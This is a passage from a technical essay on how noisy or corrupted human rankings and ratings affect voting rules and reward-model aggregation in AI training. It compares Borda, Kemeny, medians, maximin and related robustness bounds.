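where $n$ is the number of people. The constant depends only on $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$, so the same lead is enough for any number of people and options and any set of true rankings. The chance of failure falls exponentially as people join.

The proof starts with the noise in one person's ranking. Braverman and Mossel had already shown that the chance of Mallows noise moving an option down by $s$ or more places is at most $\varphi^s/(1-\varphi)$, and the same limit applies to moves upwards. At $\varphi = 0.5$, an option moves down ten or more places at most 0.2% of the time.

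For the average score of $x$ to fall by $s$, the drops in individual rankings must add up to at least $ns$ places. Because the errors are independent, any particular way of dividing these places among the $n$ people has a probability of at most $\varphi^{ns}/(1-\varphi)^n$. Multiplying by the number of ways to divide them gives

$$\Pr[\text{average falls by at least } s] \le \left(\frac{2e(n+ns-1)}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\varphi^s}{1-\varphi}\right)^{n}.$$

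As $s$ grows, the first fraction grows linearly while $\varphi^s$ shrinks exponentially, so the bracket eventually falls below one, and raising it to the power $n$ makes it tiny. If $x$ leads by $2s$, then $y$ can catch up only if $x$ falls by at least $s$ or $y$ rises by at least $s$, so the probability that $y$ catches up is at most twice the bound. The last step replaces $\varphi$ with its upper bound in terms of $\beta$ and $\kappa$, which shows how large $s$ has to be.

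The guarantee is very cautious. With 100 people and $\varphi = 0.5$, the bound gives no useful limit on the chance of failure for a lead of 12 places, but puts it below one in ten quadrillion for a lead of 14. The jump comes from the method of proof. A rough normal approximation suggests that a lead of two places would be safe between two options in the middle of most rankings.

Independence is a more serious assumption. The charity's programs all describe a recipient by the same seven features, such as driving distance and the time since the last donation. If everyone also cares about an eighth feature, all the predictions miss it in the same way, and adding more people won't remove the error from the average.

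### How noise reverses a clear majority

Kahng and colleagues also prove that noise can change the result of every pairwise-majority-consistent rule, a family that includes Kemeny and Copeland. For any $\varphi$ between 0 and 1 and any three or more options, they construct true rankings in which the majority preferences have no cycles and every head-to-head winner leads by a fixed share of the group. In a large enough group, the majority preferences in the noisy rankings almost certainly have no cycles either, but two options have changed places. Every rule in the family must follow the majorities in both cases, so each returns a different ranking from the noisy data than from the true rankings.

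In their construction with $\varphi = 0.25$ and ten options, 60% of people rank $x$ first, $y$ second and the other eight options in a fixed order. The remaining 40% rank $y$ first, then the same eight in the same order, and $x$ last.

| | The 60% | The 40% | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly prefer $x$ to $y$ | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Recorded as preferring $x$ to $y$ | 80% | 0.002% | 48% |

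Supporters of $x$ rank it directly above $y$, so noise swaps the two with probability $0.25/1.25$, or 20%. Supporters of $y$ rank it nine places above $x$, so noise almost never reverses their order. The recorded share for $x$ is therefore $0.6 \times 0.8$, or 48%. If a coin toss settles ties, $y$ wins the contest about 74% of the time with 100 people, 98% with 1,000 and practically always with 10,000.

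This is the same problem of unequal error rates as in the two-option case, but here nobody has a special reason to misreport. The same noise formula applies to everyone, so error rates differ only because of where people place the two options.

To complete the proof, Kahng and colleagues have to rule out a cycle in the noisy majorities, because the family's rules can give different rankings when there is one. In the example, $x$ still wins 55% to 45% against the option that its supporters rank third, and it beats the others by more. Everyone agrees on the order of those options, so it stays the same. The noisy majorities therefore rank $y$ first, $x$ second and the rest in their original order. The probability of any other pattern falls exponentially as the number of people grows.

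In a large group, noise can't reverse a majority above $(1+\varphi)/2$, because each supporter of $x$ keeps the right order with a probability of at least $1/(1+\varphi)$. With many options, the construction reverses almost any majority below that limit. The limit is 62.5% at $\varphi = 0.25$ and 75% at $\varphi = 0.5$, but only 50.5% at $\varphi = 0.01$. The theorem holds however small the noise is, but small noise can reverse only narrow majorities.

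### A stable result can be the wrong one

On the true rankings in this example, $y$ has an average Borda score of 8.4 and $x$ has 5.4. Noise changes these to about 8.2 and 5.3, so the order stays the same. But this order puts $y$ above $x$ even though 60% of people think $x$ is the best of all ten options.

On the noisy rankings, Borda and Kemeny both put $y$ first. Without noise, Borda would still have put $y$ first, but Kemeny would have put $x$ first. If a 60% majority ought to decide, $x$ should win, so noise made Kemeny's result wrong, while Borda's was wrong with or without noise. If it matters more that 40% of people put $x$ last, then $y$ should win, Borda's result was right in both cases, and noise happened to correct Kemeny's.

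Plurality also keeps its winner here, but its winner is $x$. The share of first places is 60% for $x$ and 40% for $y$ on the true rankings, and about 45% and 41% on the noisy ones. Since two rules can each keep their noise-free winner and still disagree, the case for Borda needs other support, such as its guarantee on average welfare under certain noise models.

### Two kinds of lead

Kahng and colleagues warn that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because Borda leads and head-to-head margins measure different things. A large lead on one scale may be small on the other, and one can build an example in which Borda is the rule that fails.

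Suppose there are ten options and $\varphi = 0.5$. 79% of people rank a divisive option $d$ first and the other 21% rank it last, while everybody ranks a consensus option $c$ third. Without noise, the average Borda scores are 7.11 for $d$ and 7.00 for $c$. Mallows noise pulls extreme positions towards the middle, because an option in first place can only move down. The expected average falls to 6.54 for $d$ and 6.60 for $c$, so Borda will rank $c$ above $d$ in a large enough group. Pairwise majority will still rank $d$ above $c$, although the share preferring $d$ falls from 79% to 61%.

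This is consistent with the positive theorem, which covers only leads far larger than 0.11 places. With ten options and this much noise, a lead of more than about a quarter of a place is safe in a large group. By contrast, noise can reverse head-to-head majorities of well over 60%. Borda looks sturdier than pairwise majority under Mallows noise, though it isn't immune.

For any number of options, noise changes an option's expected average rank by at most $\varphi/(1-\varphi)$ places, which is how far an option that everyone ranks first would fall if the list were endless. A Borda lead of more than twice that is safe in a large group, and many smaller leads are too. The table applies both limits to a program with 90% accuracy.

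| $\kappa$ | $\varphi$ | Safe majority | Safe Borda lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.11 | above 56% | above 0.25 places |
| 10 | 0.71 | above 86% | above 5 places |
| 30 | 0.90 | above 95% | above 17.5 places |

A measured accuracy of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparisons the developer tested. The table also shows that Borda suits long lists, because a lead of five places is modest among several hundred options, while the pairwise majority needed for safety stays at 86% however many options there are.

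With three options, such as *Object*, *Warn* and *Persuade*, Mallows noise shrinks all expected Borda leads by the same factor, 0.43 at $\varphi = 0.5$. Only chance can then reverse a lead, and this becomes less likely as the group grows. A pairwise majority can reverse even in a large group. If 60% of people rank *Warn* first, *Object* second and *Persuade* third, while 40% rank *Object* first, *Persuade* second and *Warn* last, the same noise lowers the expected recorded share preferring *Warn* to *Object* from 60% to 49.5%.

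### Simulated rankings of 40 options

Kahng and colleagues also tested Borda by simulation, with 100 people and 40 options. They drew each person's true ranking from a Mallows distribution, centered on one order with probability $p$ and on the reverse order otherwise. They then added fresh Mallows noise to the rankings many times and counted how often Borda put each pair of options in the wrong order. In each run they used one value of $\varphi$, from 0.1 to 0.9, for both the differences between people and the noise.

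When everyone's rankings varied around the same order ($p = 1$), Borda made no mistakes for $\varphi$ up to 0.3. The highest error rate across all lead sizes was below 1% at $\varphi = 0.4$, around 10% at 0.5 and near 50% at 0.9. In every setting, the error rate fell quickly as the true lead grew.

The researchers conclude that the error rate depends on the size of the lead and not on how they generated the true rankings. Their graphs support this only roughly. At $\varphi = 0.4$, the highest error rate rises from below 1% to around 40% when the group splits evenly between the two opposite orders ($p = 0.5$). This is probably because they put all leads of less than one place in a single bin. When the two camps cancel each other out, many options have almost equal averages, so most leads in that bin are tiny.

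The simulation included Borda but no pairwise rule. Its results show that Borda tolerates a good deal of noise on these rankings, but not whether Kemeny or Copeland would have done worse.

### Redrawn ballots and the Borda is Stablest conjecture

*Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) directly compares voting rules under a different kind of noise. Each ballot stays the same with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise becomes a completely random ranking. The effect on a pairwise majority doesn't depend on how far apart voters ranked the two options. If a fifth of the ballots are replaced, a 60% majority falls to 58% whether its supporters ranked the options side by side or at opposite ends.

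Under this noise, pairwise majorities shrink towards one half but never reverse in expectation, so the negative theorem of Kahng and colleagues no longer applies. Their result depends on the assumption that noise confuses neighbouring options more than distant ones. The kidney studies give that assumption some support, since people were less consistent when choosing between patients they valued similarly. But options that are close in rank may not be close in value, since someone may strongly prefer their first choice to their second.

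Heilman's simulations estimate how often noise changes the winner. They start from random true rankings, so most contests are close. Instant-runoff voting is the single-winner form of the single transferable vote.

| Rule | 3 options, 1% redrawn | 3 options, 10% redrawn | 4 options, 1% redrawn | 4 options, 10% redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda count | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
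| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Instant-runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

Kemeny is nearly as stable as Borda here, although it belongs to the family that fails in the theorem. Copeland is much less stable than either, perhaps partly because it uses only the winner of each pairwise contest and so produces many ties. "Pairwise rules" is therefore too broad a category for predicting stability under this noise.

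Heilman at first thought it reasonable to expect instant-runoff voting to be the most stable ranked rule. After the simulations suggested otherwise, he proposed the *Borda is Stablest* conjecture. It covers rules that give each person little influence, give each option an equal chance of winning, and never elect a *Condorcet loser*. The conjecture is that when many people rank the options independently and at random, none of these rules preserves the winner better than Borda, except by a margin that vanishes as individual influence shrinks.

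Plurality can elect a Condorcet loser, an option that loses every head-to-head contest. If 40% of people rank *Persuade* first, and the other 60% rank it last and split their first choices equally between *Object* and *Warn*, *Persuade* wins. Borda can't elect a Condorcet loser, because an option's Borda score is the total of its votes in all its head-to-head contests. A Condorcet loser receives less than half of the votes in each, so its score is below average and some other option must score higher. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) cites a 1976 proof that Borda is the only rule awarding points by rank position that never elects a Condorcet loser.

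Heilman imposed this condition to exclude plurality, which counts only first choices. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell had already proposed a conjecture about plurality, *Plurality is Stablest*, in 2004 while studying the limits of efficient algorithms. The conjecture extends the Majority Is Stablest theorem to three or more options, replacing majority rule with plurality and keeping the same conditions on balance and influence.

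The two conjectures are closely linked because, in a large group of random voters, Borda and plurality are equally stable. With three options, we can represent the totals as a point in a plane, and each option wins if the point falls in its own 120-degree sector. Noise moves the point, and the winner changes when the point crosses into another sector. Both rules give the same picture, with a correlation of $\rho = 1-\varepsilon$ between the original point and the noisy one. From the formula for these sectors in Heilman (2026), *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT*, we get

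$$\Pr[\text{winner changes}] = \frac23 - \frac{3}{4\pi^2}\Bigl(\arccos^2(-\rho) - \arccos^2(\rho/2)\Bigr).$$

The limit is 6.7% when noise replaces 1% of ballots and 20.9% when it replaces 10%, in line with the simulations. Heilman proves that if "Plurality is Stablest" holds at a given noise level, no balanced ranked rule with small influences can beat the limit at that level. Borda reaches the limit and never elects a Condorcet loser, so "Borda is Stablest" would also hold at that level.

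Neither conjecture is fully settled, but there are partial results for three options. Heilman and Tarter (2020), in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations*, proved Plurality is Stablest for correlations $\rho$ between zero and some small positive constant. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023) extended the range to almost 0.1. In August 2026 Heilman extended it to 0.4, which covers all cases in which noise replaces at least 60% of the ballots. Because the two conjectures are linked, Borda is Stablest also holds for three options in that range.

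No developer would trust the result at these levels of noise. By the formula above, when noise replaces 60% of the ballots, the winner changes 51% of the time, compared with 67% if the new winner were random. The conjectures remain unproved for the error rates that matter in practice. Heilman expects that small improvements are possible but that it will be hard to cover all correlations with one argument. When the correlation is near zero, the problem is mainly about decomposing a function into waves, whereas near one it is mainly about finding regions with the shortest boundaries.

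With four or more options, both conjectures are largely open. The proof for three options begins by rearranging the winning regions into arcs on circles around the origin. For four options, the circles become spheres and the regions should become spherical triangles, but no known method rearranges four regions into that shape.

*On the Propeller Conjecture* (Heilman, October 2026) simplified OpenAI's proof of a related geometric conjecture from 2008. In that problem, too, the best division of space consists of three 120-degree sectors, however many regions are allowed. The proof doesn't apply to balanced voting rules, because they must give every option an equal chance of winning, while the geometric problem doesn't restrict the size of the regions.

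Heilman notes that Plurality is Stablest is false without the requirement of equal chances, so even a complete proof wouldn't show that plurality or Borda is the most stable rule when some options are more popular than others. A developer might also replace the condition about Condorcet losers with a requirement that any option that wins every head-to-head contest, as $x$ does in the ten-option example, must win overall. Borda violates that requirement, and Heilman has no guess about which rule would then be the most stable.

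## Worst-case bounds for rankings and scores

The guarantee for large Borda leads holds only if errors follow an assumed pattern, such as Mallows noise that is independent across people. Real errors may not fit such a pattern, since one ambiguous phrase might lead half of all raters to swap the same two answers. A worst-case bound covers this case too, because it assumes only a limit on the amount of error and holds even for the most damaging errors within that limit.

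### Rankings as damaged copies of a message

Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016), in *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, treat each ballot as a possibly flawed copy of a single true ranking, like one of several copies of a message that an engineer sends and compares to protect against interference. They assume that the ballots order at most $t$ pairs of options wrongly on average, but nothing else about how the errors arise.

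Suppose five people rank the three answers to the biased manager. Two report *Object*, *Warn*, *Persuade*. The others report *Object*, *Persuade*, *Warn*; *Warn*, *Object*, *Persuade*; and *Persuade*, *Object*, *Warn*. If we know that the average error is at most 1.5 pairs, we can compare each of the six possible rankings with the ballots:

| Possible true ranking | Average distance from the ballots |
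| --- | --- |
| Object, Warn, Persuade | 0.8 |
| Object, Persuade, Warn | 1.0 |
| Warn, Object, Persuade | 1.4 |
| Persuade, Object, Warn | 1.6 |
| Warn, Persuade, Object | 2.0 |
| Persuade, Warn, Object | 2.2 |

Only the first three rankings can be the true one. The worst-case optimal rule returns the ranking that minimizes the largest distance to any of these candidates. Here that is *Object*, *Warn*, *Persuade*, which has at most one pair in the wrong order.

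In general, the rule returns a ranking with at most $2t$ wrong pairs. To see why, take any two rankings $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ that could be the truth. For every ballot $\sigma_i$,

$$d(\sigma,\sigma') \le d(\sigma,\sigma_i) + d(\sigma_i,\sigma').$$

Each term on the right averages at most $t$ over the ballots, so all the candidates lie within $2t$ of one another. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest average distance to the ballots, so it is always a candidate and has the same guarantee, even if nobody knows $t$. The Kemeny ranking is hard to compute for long lists, but a developer can instead pick the ballot closest on average to the others, which has at most $3t$ wrong pairs.

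More ballots don't improve the $2t$ bound. If half of the people swap the top two options and the other half report the true ranking, the average error is half a pair. Either order of those two options then fits the data equally well, however many ballots there are.

The same inequality gives a different guarantee when people truly disagree. Suppose ballots differ from their voters' true rankings by $t$ pairs on average. The errors change the average distance between the ballots and any fixed ranking by at most $t$. The Kemeny ranking of the noisy ballots therefore disagrees with people's true rankings by at most $2t$ more pairs per person, on average, than the best possible ranking does. Noise can change the Kemeny ranking a great deal only if the old and new rankings were almost equally good by Kemeny's measure. That measure counts disagreements without weighing their importance, whereas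 distortion measures the worst-case loss of welfare.

### Ballots that can contain anything

In some datasets, most people answer carefully while a few answer at random or take part in a campaign. For these datasets, it makes more sense to assume a maximum number of bad ballots and let each one be as wrong as possible.

The Kemeny ranking has the smallest total distance from the ballots, just as the median has the smallest total distance from a set of numbers. Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025), in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, prove that results of this kind resist a minority of bad reports whenever the distance obeys the triangle inequality. If $k$ bad ballots join $n$ good ones, and $k$ is less than $n$, the result moves by at most

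$$\frac{2}{n-k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(\bar\sigma,\sigma_i),$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the Kemeny ranking of the good ballots. The contents of the bad ballots don't appear in this formula. In one of their examples, four people rank five options, and each ballot is one pair away from the consensus. A fifth ballot that reverses the consensus can change at most two of the ten pairs.

The bound is useful only if the good ballots mostly agree, because the sum grows with their disagreement. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, give an example with four options in which altering fewer than 5% of the ballots reverses more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. They find that the ranking is hard to change when nearly everyone reports the same order, and very fragile when people are almost indifferent. Two closely matched options are vulnerable even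 if everybody agrees about the rest, so a few fake reviews can lift a product above its nearest rival. To make the result more robust, their algorithm starts from the Kemeny ranking and ties options that the ballots barely separate. In their experiments this worked without losing precision. A developer who needs one winner must still break any tie for first place, but will know that the ballots were too close to settle it.

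Long lists with a lot of noise contain many near-ties. Under Mallows noise with $\varphi = 0.99$, a ballot puts two neighbouring options in the right order only 50.3% of the time. If an attacker replaces 5% of a large set of ballots with the exact reverse of the true ranking, most ballots will have the wrong order for every pair of options up to 15 places apart.

*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) describes a method that limits the damage. It represents each ballot as a list of positions, one for each option. Averaging these positions and sorting the options by their averages would give the Borda ranking, but the method first filters out the influence of ballots that make the positions vary in ways Mallows noise would not produce. The expected variation depends on the true ranking, so the method starts with a rough ranking and repeatedly uses the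 ranking and the filter to improve each other.

If the corrupted share $\varepsilon$ is below 10%, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\varphi}.$$

The error here is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between each option's position and its correct position. An error of 20 could mean that one option is 20 places out or that 400 options are each one place out. The bound doesn't grow with the number of options, but the number of ballots required does. With ten options and 5% corruption, the theorem requires 40,000 ballots multiplied by logarithmic factors.

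For the short rankings common in AI training, head-to-head majorities may protect well enough. At $\varphi = 0.5$, about two thirds of honest ballots order any two neighbours correctly, so an attacker has to replace a sixth of a large set of ballots to reverse a majority. Both this calculation and the theorem assume that honest voters share one true ranking.

### One changed vote

Majority rule between two options resists hostile changes better than any other balanced rule, but it can't protect a tied result from them. Rules that combine rankings can't either. In *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka calculate the chance that the winner stays the same after one random swap of neighbouring options on a ballot, given the worst possible set of ballots for each rule. With ten options, this chance is at least 89% for plurality and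 Bucklin's rule, but it can be as low as 10% for the Borda count and 11% for Copeland's rule.

Plurality does well because it counts only first choices. Of the nine possible swaps on a ballot, only the one between first and second place can affect it. Borda's worst case is a ten-way tie, in which almost any swap puts a new option in front. The theorem that Borda withstands noise still holds, because it applies only when the winner has a large lead. Plurality's guarantee also weakens as errors accumulate. After ten random swaps, the bound guarantees only a 31% chance that the winner is unchanged.

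Some decisions call for several winners. A developer might ask the public to approve or reject hundreds of proposed principles for an AI and then adopt the best ten. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) shows that one changed approval can replace at most one winner under approval voting, which picks the options with the most approvals, but can replace all the winners under the rules designed to represent different groups.

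Changing one approval can replace every member of the winning committee. Suppose a developer will adopt a committee of three principles from six, $A_1$ to $A_3$ and $B_1$ to $B_3$. Nine people each approve one $A$ and one $B$, with every combination occurring once, and a tenth person approves only $A_1$. The Chamberlin-Courant rule gives a committee one point for each person who approves at least one member. The three $A$s together score 10, and every other committee scores less. A committee with both $A_1$ and $B_2$, for instance, includes both choices of one person and leaves someone else with none. If the tenth person switches from $A_1$ to $B_1$, the three $B$s become the unique winners. The same happens under proportional approval voting, which also gives half a point for a person's second approved member and a third of a point for the third.

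Nine of the ten people have exactly one approved principle on the committee both before and after all its members are replaced. The number of replaced members measures the committee's stability but is a poor measure of how much anyone has lost.

Adding up scores doesn't guarantee stability either. In satisfaction approval voting, each person has one point and divides it equally among the options they approve. Approving one more option reduces the share of every other option on that ballot, and in a tied contest this can change every member of the winning committee. Moving an approval from one option to another doesn't affect the other shares, so it changes at most one member.

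### Means, medians and extreme scores

A score can be much further from the truth than a ranking of a few options can. Suppose ten people rate *Warn* at 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The person who meant 8 might read the scale backwards and enter −8, or type −80 into a form that accepts any number. In the last column of the table, the people who meant 7 and 8 both enter −80. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging.

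| Rule | Accurate scores | One −8 | One −80 | Two −80s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 5.0 | 3.4 | −3.8 | −12.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | −6.4 |
| Median | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

A result's *breakdown point* is the smallest share of bad reports that can move it without limit. Nienkötter and colleagues attribute the difference between the mean and the median to how each treats distance. The median minimises the total distance to the reports and has a breakdown point of one half. The mean minimises the total squared distance, which gives faraway reports more influence, so a single one can move it any distance.

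Protecting against bad reports reduces accuracy somewhat when all errors are ordinary. The next table shows approximate figures for 100 people whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. In the last column, one rater in ten makes errors five times as large.

| Rule | Bad reports tolerated | Typical miss, normal errors | Typical miss, some careless raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
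| Trimmed mean (10 dropped at each end) | 10 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Median | 49 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

With normal errors, the median needs about 157 people to match the accuracy of the mean with 100. The mean does worst when some raters are careless. The repeated harm ratings in PluriHarms look more like careless rating than normal error, since most people's ratings barely changed and a large minority's changed a lot. The trimmed mean loses little accuracy in either case, provided the share of bad reports stays below the share it trims.

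A slider with fixed end points also limits the damage, because nobody can then enter a −80.

When people rate several criteria at once, each person's ratings form a point in space. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to them, and it also tolerates just under half of the reports being bad. Taking a separate median for each criterion can produce an odd combination. If three people each divide 100 points among three criteria and each gives everything to a different one, the separate medians are all zero, while the geometric median gives each criterion a third of the points. When errors are normally distributed with the same spread on every criterion, the geometric median is also more efficient than the ordinary median. With two criteria, the geometric median of 100 reports is about as accurate as the mean of 79, and with ten criteria it is about as accurate as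 the mean of 95.

If reports have different weights, the bad reports' share of the total weight matters, not their number. Nienkötter and colleagues give an example in which one of three reports has more weight than the other two combined and can move the median anywhere. This could affect a developer who gives large weights to a small country's few raters to balance the sample.

None of these rules corrects an error that shifts everyone's ratings by the same amount in the same direction, because each rule's result shifts by that amount too. The rules can also disagree even when every report is accurate. If 60 people rate an answer at 2 and 40 rate it at −10, the median is 2 and the mean is −2.8. The median is stable here because it doesn't depend on how strongly the minority objects, which a developer may need to know.

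### Why maximin magnifies random error

Maximin is meant to protect the person who likes a result least, but when scores are noisy, it often protects the person whose score has the largest error.

Suppose 100 people all truly rate an answer at 4, and their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 100 errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest report will be around −8.5. A larger sample makes the average more accurate, but it also makes the lowest report more extreme, with the expected lowest error going from 1.5 standard deviations below zero for ten people to 3.2 for 1,000.

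Lowering all scores by the same amount would not change which answer is chosen, but the lowest report also varies more from sample to sample than the average does. This makes maximin, which compares the lowest reports, less reliable than the mean. If everyone's true rating is 4 for one answer and 3 for another, and the scale has no end points, then with 100 people the mean picks the worse answer about 8% of the time and maximin about 36%. With 10,000 people, the mean almost never picks the worse answer, but maximin still does about 30% of the time.

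Maximin also penalises answers that are hard to rate. Suppose everyone truly values one answer at 4 and another at 0. The better answer is complicated, so its ratings have errors of 5 points, compared with 2 points for the simpler one. The lowest ratings will be around −8.5 for the better answer and −5 for the simpler one, so maximin will usually choose the answer everyone likes less, and adding people makes this mistake more likely.

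A developer can still partly protect the worst-off by averaging scores within groups and then protecting the group with the lowest average. If the same 100 people form ten groups of ten, the lowest group average will be about 2.4 points too low, compared with 12.5 for the lowest individual score. However, a group's average can hide one badly affected person if the other members are content.

### The optimizer's curse

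Choosing the highest of many noisy scores has the opposite bias. Suppose 100 people rate each of a developer's 100 candidate answers, with a typical error of 5 points per rating and 0.5 points per average. Even if all the answers are equally good, the highest average is expected to be about 1.25 points above their true value. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. The winner is more likely to be an answer with a positive error, even if the errors average out to zero across all the answers.

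If the true values differ with a standard deviation of 1, the winning answer appears 2.8 points better than the average answer but is really 2.2 points better. The best available answer is 2.5 points better than average. With only four raters per answer, the winner appears 6.8 points better but is really 0.9 points better. Choosing the highest score is still better than choosing at random, but the score is a poor forecast of how much people will like the result.

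One remedy is to ask new people to rate the winner, because their errors played no part in selecting it. Another is to pull every score towards the overall average $\mu$. If the true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and an answer's average score $\bar x$ has a typical miss of $s$, the best estimate of its value is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\bar x-\mu).$$

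When every answer has the same number of raters, this lowers the winner's score but doesn't change which answer wins. It can change the winner when the numbers of raters differ. For example, let $\mu$ be 4 and $\tau$ be 1. An answer that averages 7 among four raters then has an estimated value of 4.4, which is lower than the 5.2 for an answer that averages 5.5 among 100 raters.

### When each person rates only a few options

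When there are thousands of answers, nobody can rate them all, so many have only a few raters. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) points out that the median does not protect these answers from dishonest raters. If an answer has only one rater, that person's score is the median, and a dishonest person can look for answers that no honest person has rated.

They therefore limit each person's effect directly. Their *quadratically regularised median* of the scores $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$ is the number $z$ that minimises

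$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z-\theta_n|.$$

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The extra term pulls the result towards zero with a force of $z/L$, while each rater pulls it towards their own score with a force of 1, however extreme that score is. Adding or removing one person can therefore move the result by at most $L$.

With $L = 0.1$, a single rater can raise an unrated option's score to at most 0.1, and ten raters acting together can raise it to 1. The same limit applies to honest raters, so if everyone agrees that an option deserves a 4, it takes 40 of them to bring its score up to 4, or 80 if $L$ is halved.

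People also use scales differently, which matters more when they rate different options. A common fix is to rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this gives the best of three bad answers the same score as the best of three good ones. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method can recover even unanimous preferences if it rescales each person's scores independently.

Their method, Mehestan, compares people on the options they have both rated. In their example, one person scores options 1 to 3 at −3, −2 and 0, and another scores options 2 to 4 at 0, 4 and 6. The gap between options 2 and 3 is 2 for the first person and 4 for the second. Halving the second person's scores makes the gaps equal, and then subtracting 2 makes the scores match. The combined scores are −3, −2, 0 and 1, which have the same gaps as the true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. With many people, Mehestan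 averages such comparisons, again capping each person's influence, and then applies the regularised median.

The theorem behind the method guarantees that it recovers unanimous preferences if any two people have at least two options that both rated and scored differently, and every option has at least

$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true values}}{\text{smallest gap between true values}}\right)^2$$

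raters. For the four options in the example and $L = 0.1$, this is 1,280 raters per option. If two of the options differed by only 0.1, it would be 128,000. These numbers are sufficient and may not be necessary, but they show how expensive a strict limit on influence can become.

In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 options, Mehestan recovered the true scores well when people rated enough options, and setting $L$ to 0.1 reduced its accuracy only slightly. When malicious voters joined, Mehestan did much better with this limit than without one. When each person rated very few options, stretching everyone's scores and taking the median did better than Mehestan, which had too few shared options to compare.

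The honest voters in these simulations all had the same preferences and made no random errors. They differed only in how they used the scale and which options they rated. Random error could distort the results because the method divides one score difference by another, and an error in a small difference can make the ratio very large. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method can both limit each person's influence in this way and reliably recover the preferences of a majority when the rest disagree. If they are right, this would seriously limit such methods on contested questions about AI behaviour.

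### Are these bounds too pessimistic for honest mistakes?

Worst-case bounds are often a poor guide to ordinary surveys when errors are independent, because honest mistakes aren't aimed at the weakest point of a voting rule. For example, when people rank four answers, the number OpenAI used, with Mallows noise at $\varphi = 0.5$, the average ballot gets about 1.6 of the six pairs wrong. The $2t$ bound therefore allows up to three wrong pairs in the result, however many people vote. But if everyone shares one true ranking, the majorities among 120 independent ballots will put all six pairs in the right order more than 99% of the time.

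Shared errors don't cancel like this. If a misleading phrase makes 60% of people swap the top two answers and causes no other errors, the average error is 0.6 pairs. The bound then allows one wrong pair, and in a large survey the Kemeny ranking will have exactly one.

The results about single changed votes depend on ties or one-point leads, which a developer can check for in the real data. For approval voting, Faliszewski and colleagues show how to efficiently calculate the probability that a given number of randomly added or removed approvals would change the committee. For more complicated rules, it is hard even to find how many changes would be enough, but a developer can estimate the risk by making random changes and recomputing the result.

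Procaccia, Shah and Zick stress that they don't expect a real adversary, and they tested their worst-case rule on honest mistakes. Online workers ranked four images by the number of dots they contained, or four positions of a sliding puzzle by their distance from the solution. Each set of about 20 ballots had a known correct ranking. On average, the worst-case rule came closer to the correct ranking than any of eleven other rules, including Borda, Kemeny and Copeland.

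The researchers helped the rule by giving it the true average error of each set of ballots, calculated from the correct ranking. The rule kept its advantage when they moderately overestimated the error, but not always when they underestimated it. A developer who asks people about their values has no correct ranking to calculate the error from, and would have to estimate it from retests, which miss any misreading that people repeat.

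## Average welfare when AI is trained on noisy comparisons

The worst-case bounds so far don't measure how well off people are with the result. In AI training, developers rarely choose a voting rule explicitly. They fit a reward model by minimising a *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that choosing a loss means choosing an aggregation rule. For the standard loss, we can work out which rule it is.

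### Why a reward model ranks answers by Borda count

Suppose a developer compares every pair of answers equally often and fits one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's reports. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of comparisons between answers $a$ and $c$ that $a$ wins. The fit chooses the rewards $r$ that make the recorded comparisons most likely. At the best fit, a small change in any reward no longer helps, which gives one equation for each answer $a$:

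$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(c))}}=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ when it is compared once with every other answer, and the right side is its actual average. An answer with a higher reward is more likely to beat any given answer, so it has more predicted wins and, because the two sides are equal, more actual wins. The rewards therefore rank answers by their total share of wins, which is the Borda count.

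Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for reward models that can give each answer any reward, and they show that the ranking can depart from average utility. We can fit their example to the three answers to the biased manager:

| Share of people | Object | Warn | Persuade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
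| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

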